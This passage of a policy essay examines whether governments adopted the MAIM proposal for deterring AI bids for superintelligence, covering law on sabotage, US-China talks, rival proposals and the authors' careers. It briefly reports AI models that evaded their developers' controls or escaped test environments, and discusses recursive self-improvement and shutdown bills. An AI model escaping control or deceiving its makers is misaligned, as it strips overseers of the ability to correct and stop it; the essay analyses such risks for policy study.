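The law also limits how a victim can respond. Under the positions NATO allies have published, a victim may take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be illegal) only to make the attacker stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. It may use force in self-defence only if the operation amounts to an armed attack. These limits would make a threat of severe punishment less credible, at least from a government that wants to obey the law.

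MAIM faces a greater difficulty because no settled rule forbids a state to train an AI model on its own territory. A rival that sabotaged the model would probably be breaking the law. Most NATO allies would regard a cyberattack that caused substantial physical damage as a violation of sovereignty, and bombing a data centre would clearly be a use of force. A government might plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act when the danger is grave and imminent, but the plea applies only in narrow circumstances. If governments adopted the Tallinn rules in full, they would find it harder to justify the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

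A rule can support deterrence indirectly. If allies have already agreed that tampering with an election is illegal, they can impose joint sanctions faster, and an attacker may expect them to. Participants in the 2024 meetings said the prospect of legal consequences encouraged restraint, though only governments can impose those consequences.

### Who wants a clear line?

States with strong cyber forces have a reason to avoid clear rules. Suppose a state loses 30 units a year to foreign cyber operations and gains 40 from its own. A rule that stopped both would leave it 10 worse off, even if every rival obeyed. A weaker attacker that also loses 30 but gains only 5 would be 25 better off, so it would want the rule.

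The pattern of dissent within NATO is at least consistent with this. Britain and the United States, which have some of the strongest cyber forces in the alliance, are the two members that resist a binding duty of due diligence and are least willing to treat sovereignty as a rule. The United States also declines to distinguish a use of force from the graver "armed attack" that permits self-defence, which leaves it freer than most states to answer with force. These readings are convenient for both governments, though their lawyers may sincerely believe them.

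Victims can also prefer ambiguity, because an exact threshold would show attackers how far they can safely go, as in the dispute over red lines for AI. Kasper lists the wish to keep policy and operations flexible among the reasons states hold back from publishing positions. A government that stays vague for this reason will not welcome an outside author who tries to make the line precise.

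## Have governments taken up the AI deterrence proposals?

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. Since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in March 2025, the United States and China have begun official talks on AI and agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. But as of early December 2026, neither seems to have publicly said that it would sabotage a rival's AI project or that it expected a rival to sabotage its own. Some official texts use similar terms or raise similar concerns to the proposal, and outsiders have proposed several competing schemes to the same officials.

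### A scale of adoption

Governments can take up a proposal to very different degrees, so it helps to separate the steps.

| Step | What happens | What it could add to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official names the proposal | Rivals may learn that officials know about it |
| Borrowed vocabulary | Officials use its terms in their own texts | A common language, if the terms keep their meaning |
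| Request for advice | Officials ask experts to study it | A sign that they take the problem seriously |
| Declared policy | Someone with authority to speak for the state announces it | A position that would be embarrassing to abandon |
| Matching capability | The state acquires the means to carry it out | A threat that it could carry out |
| Recognition by a rival | A rival shows that it understands the policy and plans around it | Shared expectations |

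The steps need not come in this order. A state could build the means of sabotage without mentioning MAIM, or announce a policy it could not carry out. The scale also records only what governments do, not their reasons, which are harder to determine.

### The White House and the Pentagon

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Klare (2026) quotes this line in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* to illustrate the administration's early approach of lifting rules on American companies so that they could beat Chinese companies.

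MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance. The officials who wrote the plan probably meant leadership in markets and technology, not sole possession of a superintelligence, and nothing suggests they were responding to Hendrycks and colleagues. But a Chinese official who took MAIM seriously could have read the plan as announcing a bid for the kind of dominance MAIM is meant to deter.

Two less noticed provisions of the plan relate more closely to MAIM. The plan told American agencies to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security, which MAIM also requires. It also called for military and intelligence data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, whereas under MAIM governments would limit that kind of protection. The US government wanted to watch its rivals' projects and keep rivals away from its own most sensitive systems,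 as governments usually do.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is about using AI. Its seven leading projects include AI agents for planning campaigns and a faster way to turn intelligence into weapons, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later directive reports that in May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. These steps would help American forces fight but would not stop another country from training a model.

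On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an executive order that assigned the National Security Agency to decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model" and invited developers to submit such models for government review before release. In a national security memorandum of 6 June, he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, required them to test it, and let them drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with government policy.

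Klare attributes this more cautious approach to models that had evaded their developers' controls, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws. He describes no provision in either directive for deterring a rival's AI project. If he is right, these events influenced the administration more than any outside strategy did.

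The word "superintelligence" did enter official language that September, but with a different meaning. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition of AI. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

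Trump had proposed the term at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

The order's definition of super intelligence covers even a spam filter, which is far from what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by the word. Trump seems to have unintentionally used Schelling's tactic of multiplying definitions. Anyone who now proposes a red line at "superintelligence" has to explain which meaning they intend.

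On the same day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the accord as separate from the order. The accord is a voluntary arrangement between the U.S. government and American companies, so Beijing could not learn from it how Washington would respond to a dangerous project in China.

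### Congress and the laboratories

Congress has come closer to the problem that MAIM addresses. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States could win the commercial and military race, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived." He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if both sides could verify it.

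Beall starts from much the same danger as Hendrycks and colleagues, but he proposes an agreement instead of the sabotage they propose. His written testimony does not name MAIM. According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked at the hearing about strategic surprise from automated AI research, which is close to the idea of an intelligence recursion. But AI companies talk openly about automating their research, so Moran could have thought of the question without reading a strategy paper.

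The hearing was held to get advice about superintelligence, though not about MAIM. Congress made a similar request in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI. The committee's tasks include studying how adversaries might pursue artificial general intelligence.

Moran and another representative, Ted Lieu, later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed an incident with one of its models. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order companies to shut down models that escaped their developers' control. This would let the US government stop American projects, whereas MAIM is about stopping other countries' projects.

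The closest thing to an official mention of MAIM comes from two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, who state that their views are not the laboratory's. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call MAIM a "prominent example" of arms control for military AI. They define arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous systems, whereas MAIM starts with threats and uses diplomacy to keep them stable. Even sympathetic readers close to government can therefore relay a proposal somewhat different from the original.

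### Beijing and other capitals

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, well before MAIM was proposed, China urged states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues start from a similar worry. If a Chinese official repeated the 2021 position today, that would not show whether anyone in Beijing had read their proposal.

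Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that in September 2026 China's minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned about models escaping their test environments. Fear of a rival's AI is one of the conditions for MAIM, but in Gunitsky's account the minister did not say what China would do about the danger.

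Other governments appear to have said even less. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) surveyed national policies for a United Nations research institute. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and plans to spend €2 billion on military AI by 2030. Russia has concentrated on software that helps its drone and artillery crews in Ukraine find targets. Britain, in its June 2025 defence review, likewise treated AI mainly as a way to make its forces faster and more lethal. The European Union's AI Act excludes military uses.

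These governments want AI for their own forces, but none seems to have said publicly what it would do if the United States or China came close to building a superintelligence. That matters because Hendrycks and colleagues expect every powerful state to have a reason to intervene, and Russia has the cyber forces to try.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. If either government recognised a deterrence policy held by the other, one might expect to see it in these meetings.

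At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council as announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the subject artificial intelligence throughout.

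The two governments can call their talks by different names without much harm, but a red line would require each to know what the other meant by the word that defined it.

American officials did not present the September agreement as a turning point. The US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). A week later, Trump was turning down calls for joint work on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described no major breakthroughs but said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

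In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

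In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China just before the meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls were still open afterwards (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

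The incident channel is the most concrete result, and it was easy to accept for the same reasons as the nuclear hotline of 1963. It could also make MAIM slightly safer, because a government whose training run had failed could ask its rival about the failure before retaliating. A rival that had secretly sabotaged the run would then have to admit it or lie.

Both governments have declared the incident channel to be policy and recognised each other's part in it, but neither has said anything comparable about deterrence. It is also hard to credit any particular outsider with the channel, since many people had called for one and the September agreement followed weeks of public pressure from well-known figures in technology and politics.

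### Competing advice

Officials who wanted an outsider's plan for superintelligence had several to choose from.

| Proposal | Main authors | Route to officials | Furthest step it clearly reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Publication and advocacy | Mention, by staff of a government laboratory |
| Government-led AGI project | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Formal recommendation to Congress | Borrowed vocabulary |
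| International halt | MIRI | Publication and advocacy | None, though a House committee heard a similar idea |
| Red lines for AI systems | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists who advise governments | None, though officials use similar phrases |

In its November 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The companies involved would get long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its highest priority rating for supplies.

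Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that the American government would run an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses the same idea and bases its scenario of a "US National Project" on the writings of Aschenbrenner and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barnett and Scher are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

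The commissioners may have got the idea from Aschenbrenner, whose essays drew a lot of attention. The essays came out first and covered the same subject. But people had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced the commissioners.

A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The comparison was similar to the commission's but served a different purpose, because the order directed the Department of Energy and other agencies to use AI in science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) describes the first official meeting, which brought together 24 technology companies. Congress does not appear to have funded a race to AGI.

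The idea may have spread more effectively through a person, Jacob Helberg, who sat on the commission when it made its recommendation. By February 2026 he was an under secretary of state and a member of the American delegation to an AI summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an AGI Manhattan Project, yet the commission may have strengthened their case by recommending one. A Chinese planner could dismiss a warning from three private citizens that the United States might bid for dominance, but would find it harder to dismiss a congressional body's recommendation to make such a bid.

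Barnett and Scher want governments to build, and eventually use, an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They compare this with three other strategies, one of which closely resembles MAIM.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
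| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who favour the halt but concede that it would be difficult to implement. They also object that MAIM would require AI projects to have security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. It isn't obvious that such a level of security exists, or that a government could hold its companies to it. They nonetheless see sabotage as a possible stage on the way to a halt, if states could move from threats to a verified agreement.

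American officials have rejected the international rules that a halt would need. In the Action Plan, they complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. In India, Trump's science adviser spoke of "the rejection of global governance". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump repeated the point at Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Two days before that meeting, outsiders were still making the case for restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that restraint on frontier AI was the rational choice for both states.

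The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists and policy experts from China, North America and Europe. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. The red lines would also bar AI systems from seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their makers.

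The scientists' line on self-improvement is close to MAIM's line on intelligence recursion, and they proposed it a year earlier. Unlike MAIM, it has signatories from both sides, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. This makes it a more promising focal point than a line drawn by three people in the United States, because officials in Washington and Beijing can each see that experts they already listen to have endorsed the same sentence.

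But the scientists do not say what one state should do when another crosses a line, so their proposal could only help with expectations. Neither government appears to have adopted the list. In September 2025, a larger group of scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, Washington and Beijing had come no closer to such an agreement than the unspecified "minimum guardrails" of Shenzhen.

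### Human control of nuclear weapons

Outsiders can more plausibly claim success with a narrower agreement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement.

American and Chinese experts had been discussing such questions since 2019 in a dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying led the dialogue. The participants looked for uses of AI that both countries might rule out, and nuclear command was an obvious candidate.

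The American government had also reached the position by itself. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The outsiders began talking before the official commitment, but when Biden put the idea to Xi, he was asking China to match a promise the United States had already made.

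The unofficial talks may have helped China to agree. By 2024 experts close to the Chinese government had spent five years learning what Americans meant by human control, and could tell officials that the request was probably not a trick. Soviet physicists may have played a similar role in missile defence. No public document shows that the talks changed Xi's decision, and he had little reason to refuse, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war.

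Of everything outsiders have discussed in this field, the statement ranks highest on the scale. Two heads of state declared it, and each recognised the other's commitment. It was also very easy to accept, because neither country had to give up weapons, admit inspectors or say what it would do if the other broke its word. The statement leaves open how far AI may shape the information a president sees before deciding. Each government learns something from it about the other's conduct, but it contains no threat.

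Later readers have sometimes misstated what it covered. Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement to prohibit AI control of autonomous weapons, which would be a much broader promise. Neither country has moved toward such a promise since. Of the 85 countries that attended a summit on military AI in February 2026, 35 signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

The idea of human control has nevertheless lasted. Xi applied the phrase to AI in general in September 2026, and Bessent spoke in November of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". It may be the closest the two governments have to a shared principle. But nobody argues for losing control, so the phrase does little to distinguish the projects a rival should tolerate from those it should not.

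### Why similar conduct proves little

A government can do what an author recommends without having heard of the author. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was wrecking Iranian centrifuges by 2010, and neither government needed a private author's theory of deterrence to come up with the idea.

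This kind of evidence is weak. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that MAIM has influenced American policy. She then learns that American agencies are collecting intelligence on Chinese AI projects. If she thought such collection was 95 per cent likely with MAIM's influence and 90 per cent likely without it, her estimate should rise only to about 21 per cent.

A distinctive phrase would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that American officials would use the words "AI malfunction" in a threat is 30 per cent if MAIM influenced them and 1 per cent if it did not. Hearing the phrase should raise her estimate of the chance that MAIM influenced them from 20 to about 88 per cent. Not hearing it should lower her estimate only to about 15 per cent, because officials can adopt an idea without using its name.

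Sabotaging a foreign data centre would probably be illegal, so a government that planned to do it would be unlikely to cite a paper recommending it. Official silence is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not the paper had any influence.

The same problem affects the rest of the strategy, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sums up as nonproliferation and competitiveness. American policy fits these parts much better than it fits deterrence, since the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China and subsidises chip factories at home. But it passed the main subsidy law in August 2022 and began the restrictions that October, so Hendrycks and colleagues were recommending more of what the government was already doing.

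### Policies that rivals cannot see

A government may have adopted something like MAIM in secret. An American president, for example, could have ordered the armed forces to prepare attacks on Chinese data centres and approved a classified definition of the projects that would justify an attack. No outsider could rule this out from public documents.

Such an order would give the United States a capability, but it would not affect what China did, because China would not know about the order.

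Suppose a Chinese spy then found the order. Beijing would have reason to fear an attack and might hold back. A threat can work this way because only the threatened state has to believe it. For the two states to agree on a line, Washington would also have to know that Beijing had learned of it. If Washington did not know about the spy, it could not tell whether Chinese restraint was a response to its line. It might still expect China to go ahead, and so might attack on a false alarm.

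The two governments could also reach a secret understanding. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The public did not learn of this for years, but President Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew, and each knew that the other knew. Trump and Xi could in principle have exchanged warnings about AI privately too. If they did, the governments would have created the shared expectation by talking to each other, and a published text could have contributed at most the idea.

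Secrecy has already weakened one official threshold as a possible focal point. The National Security Agency's threshold for covered frontier models would probably be far more conspicuous in Beijing than one set by any private author, even though its purpose is to review American models. But the government has kept the review framework confidential, so neither the American public nor Chinese officials can read it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework so that Americans could see how the process works.

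## Does it matter who the authors are?

When a government keeps its thresholds secret, its rivals study the people who might know them. A Chinese analyst who read *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 could have looked up its three authors. One had chaired two bodies that advised the American government on military technology, another ran a company that worked for the Pentagon, and the third had built a well-known organisation that warns about AI. The same paper by three unknown graduate students would probably have attracted less attention, though attention alone is not enough for a deterrence regime.

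An author's standing has several parts, and they affect expectations and threats differently.

| What the author brings | Could it help rivals expect the same conduct? | Could it make a threat believable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes, if officials in both capitals respect the same experts | Slightly. An expert can show that sabotage would work, but not that a president would order it |
| Past office | Yes, because the press and officials pay attention | Sometimes. A former official can reveal how leaders really thought, which may also weaken a threat |
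| Access | Yes, because rivals may assume that officials have read the text | A little. Rivals may take the text as a hint of policy |
| Nationality | It may help at home and hurt abroad | Only if it leads rivals to think that the author's government agrees |
| Interest | It depends on whether readers share the interest | Rarely, though advice against an author's own interest is more convincing |

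An author's standing does not change what a government would lose by backing down, so it cannot replace a commitment. At most, it can change a rival's estimate of what that government already intends.

### Three careers

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and executive chairman of Google, then of its parent company, until January 2018. In 2016 he became chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defence. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. When the commission closed in October 2021, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private institute that continued the commission's work under its former executive director. He also wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger, published in 2021 and 2024.

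Foreign readers have a reason to take Schmidt's advice seriously. In March 2021 his commission urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in chipmaking, partly through export controls. Nineteen months later Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials had begun tightening such controls before the commission reported, so its advice may not have caused the decision. But someone in Beijing who read the report in 2021 would have had some warning.

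Schmidt has also invested heavily in the industry he advises on. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and investment firms connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, though it found no sign that he had broken any rules. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and his company Swift Beat agreed in July 2025 to make drones for Ukraine. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he told Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI was not a bubble and that Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's had at its best. In TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*, he complains that "our industry" does a terrible job of marketing its benefits.

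Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 to prepare the data that companies use to train AI models. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Scale an agreement worth up to $249 million. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump that America must win "the AI war". On 5 March 2025, the day *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Scale announced a contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to use AI agents in military planning. Thunderforge's first users were to include the military command that would be responsible for any war with China.

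Three months later Wang moved to Meta, which paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and put him in charge of its new Superintelligence Labs. He helped to write a plan for deterring reckless bids for superintelligence, and he now runs one of the laboratories trying to build it. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

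In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI, Wang posted that models would clearly be able to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which closely resembles the intelligence recursion that he, Hendrycks and Schmidt wanted states to deter. But his examples of restraint, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Superintelligence is arriving*, came from his own company. Meta had delayed a model for months, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Lichtenberg does not report that Wang mentioned sabotage by rival governments.

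Dan Hendrycks has the strongest technical record of the three. As a researcher at Berkeley he created tests that AI companies later used widely, and in 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the centre published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. He also advises Elon Musk's company xAI and, since November 2024, Scale. Each pays him a salary of one dollar, to avoid a conflict of interest. The three authors' organisations were nevertheless close. Around the time the strategy was released, the Center for AI Safety and Scale published a joint paper on whether AI models lie.

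### Access or partisanship?

These careers suggest that officials would at least hear the argument. On 9 April 2025, five weeks after publication, Schmidt and Wang testified to a House committee about energy for AI and American competitiveness. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, had just become Trump's science adviser. Musk, whose company Hendrycks advised, was then working in the White House.

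Access did not lead to public adoption of MAIM. Kratsios later rejected global governance of AI, and that position would make a regime of mutual inspection harder to build.

The same careers can make the advice look partisan. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their introduction that their approach would help "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront." The head of the centre's campaigning arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, commended the strategy as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the authors wanted China to accept a permanent second place.

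The authors' commercial interests do not clearly favour or oppose the strategy as a whole. The chapter on competitiveness recommends AI-enabled weapons and more use of AI by the armed forces, which would bring business to Schmidt and, at the time, Wang. Deterrence is less obviously good for them, since it would leave data centres that their companies use or pay for open to attack. On the other hand, the authors oppose a government-run Manhattan Project for AI, which could have put private laboratories under official control.

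Advice can gain weight when it runs against the adviser's known leanings. Randall Calvert explained why in a 1985 article on biased political advice. Suppose a hawkish adviser recommends a tough policy 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A listener who starts out evenly divided should be only 54 per cent confident in the tough policy after the adviser recommends it, but 80 per cent confident in restraint if the adviser recommends that instead.

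Some of what Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend is surprising in this sense. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview recorded that March, Hendrycks called the American laboratories "basically an open book" to Chinese spies. But he argued against trying to secure them against a superpower, because the effort would take years, harm competitiveness and make the situation less stable. A Chinese reader might find that reassuring, coming from an American with ties to a defence contractor. However, he also wanted the United States to spy more on foreign projects and to prepare cyberattacks on data centres and nearby power plants. Readers in Beijing could focus on whichever position confirmed what they already believed.

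Nationality is also a problem, because all three authors work in the United States and no Chinese expert signed the strategy, though Chinese experts had signed the red lines proposed in Beijing in 2024. Hendrycks said in the interview that he did not think the idea had China's attention yet, and that he was describing where the world might be later.

### What officials say they read

Several surveys have asked American officials how they use outside research. For the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) contacted 915 people who had held senior national security posts under the two Bushes and Bill Clinton, and 234 answered. The respondents averaged 24 years in government.

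Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, signed the invitation to the survey, and Avey and Desch thought his signature was indispensable to the response rate of about 25 per cent. For a later survey, Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, signed the invitations to security officials. The report on a third survey, in 2022, mentions no famous signatory, and only 8 per cent of those contacted replied. Its organisers also wrote to many more people and sometimes had to use general contact forms, so the lack of a famous signatory may explain only part of the drop.

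In the 2011 survey, 99 per cent of respondents knew the theory of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Of those who knew it, 59 per cent had read about it in scholarly books like those by Brodie and Schelling, and 86 per cent were at least somewhat confident that it was correct. Yet only 56 per cent said that it influenced their own work for the government. MAIM could have about this much influence at best, since MAD had half a century of arsenals and treaties behind it.

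The idea of a focal point comes from mathematics that most officials did not find useful. Only 4 per cent called formal models very useful, and 59 per cent thought they were of little or no use. Several nonetheless named Schelling's work as an example of useful research, perhaps because he wrote in plain prose about problems they recognised. One respondent, asked for an example of useless research, replied that even a false theory can explain events "if someone with power believes it is true".

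Avey and Desch also concluded that the gap between the scientific aims of international relations scholars and the needs of policymakers was widest at the top of government and tended to be wider among more educated officials, according to LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014). The leaders who would have to approve a threat of sabotage may therefore be the hardest for scholars to reach. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* cautions that the respondents were fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, although research often enters government through junior staff.

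The second survey reached 625 officials who had worked on security, trade or development. TRIP (2018), a research project at the College of William & Mary, published the results, including how important various sources of information were to the officials' jobs.

| Source | Very important | Somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 70% | 22% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 63% | 30% |
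| Think-tank reports | 42% | 53% |
| Policy journals | 36% | 54% |
| Scholarly journal articles | 19% | 46% |
| Academic books | 7% | 42% |
| Social media | 2% | 22% |

A privately published strategy that newspapers cover is therefore in a reasonably good position. Just over half of the officials also thought it very important to look for academic research for an outside perspective, and 47 per cent thought it very important to do so when facing a novel problem. Hendrycks was counting on something similar. He said in the podcast that he and his co-authors published when they did because AI might suddenly become a pressing concern, and officials would then have "at least something lying around".

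In a question more relevant to focal points, TRIP's researchers asked officials which description best fit how they used social science. Sixty-eight per cent said that it provided the background or framework for their work, 24 per cent applied it directly to specific tasks, and 8 per cent said that it gave them a common language for working with others. Officials could choose only one answer, and many probably use it in all three ways. Still, outside research seems to shape how individual officials think more often than it helps them coordinate, even with colleagues in the same government.

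The survey also contained an experiment in which the researchers told officials that 52, 74 or 93 per cent of international relations experts had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States. They then asked whether this would make the officials more likely to support it.

| Experts who favour the policy | Officials who would be more likely to support it |
|---|---|
| 52% | 27% |
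| 74% | 56% |
| 93% | 77% |

Only one of the 556 officials who answered said that expert support would put them off. The policy had no content, so officials didn't have to weigh expert support against strong opinions of their own, and they may overstate how open-minded they are. Even so, the result suggests that public disagreement among deterrence experts weakens MAIM in a way that its authors' fame cannot fix. Three-quarters of the officials were persuaded when experts nearly all agreed, but only about a quarter were persuaded when experts were divided.

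Lack of time was the main obstacle to using research, and 56 per cent of officials said it was a very significant problem for their colleagues. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy* (2022), the article based on the survey, concludes that academic findings can change the views of the officials they reach.

In *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) found that 88 per cent of about 281 officials approved of think-tank researchers contributing to policy through publications and 72 per cent through public advocacy, but only 33 per cent through lobbying the executive branch. Many of the officials had also worked outside government, 62 per cent in the private sector and 29 per cent in a think tank or private foundation, so Schmidt's moves between business and advisory posts would not have seemed strange to them.

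Persuading individual officials may not be enough. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI. Most put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and Philip Reiner write that this judgement has not been enough to make institutions act. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The people who agreed to take part may also have been more worried than their colleagues.

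All these surveys covered people in or around American policy. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of Chinese officials, whose expectations matter just as much to a regime between the two countries.

### How much does the name on the page change?

Researchers can separate the effect of an author's name from that of the argument by giving people the same text under different names. Carey Doberstein did this with civil servants in British Columbia, Canada, who rated the credibility of excerpts about the minimum wage and income tax. He describes the results in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter*. When he attributed an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a conservative think tank, to academics at the University of Toronto, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300 per cent, which would raise an even chance to about 80 per cent. When he attributed an academic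 article to a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68 per cent, which would lower an even chance to about 24 per cent.

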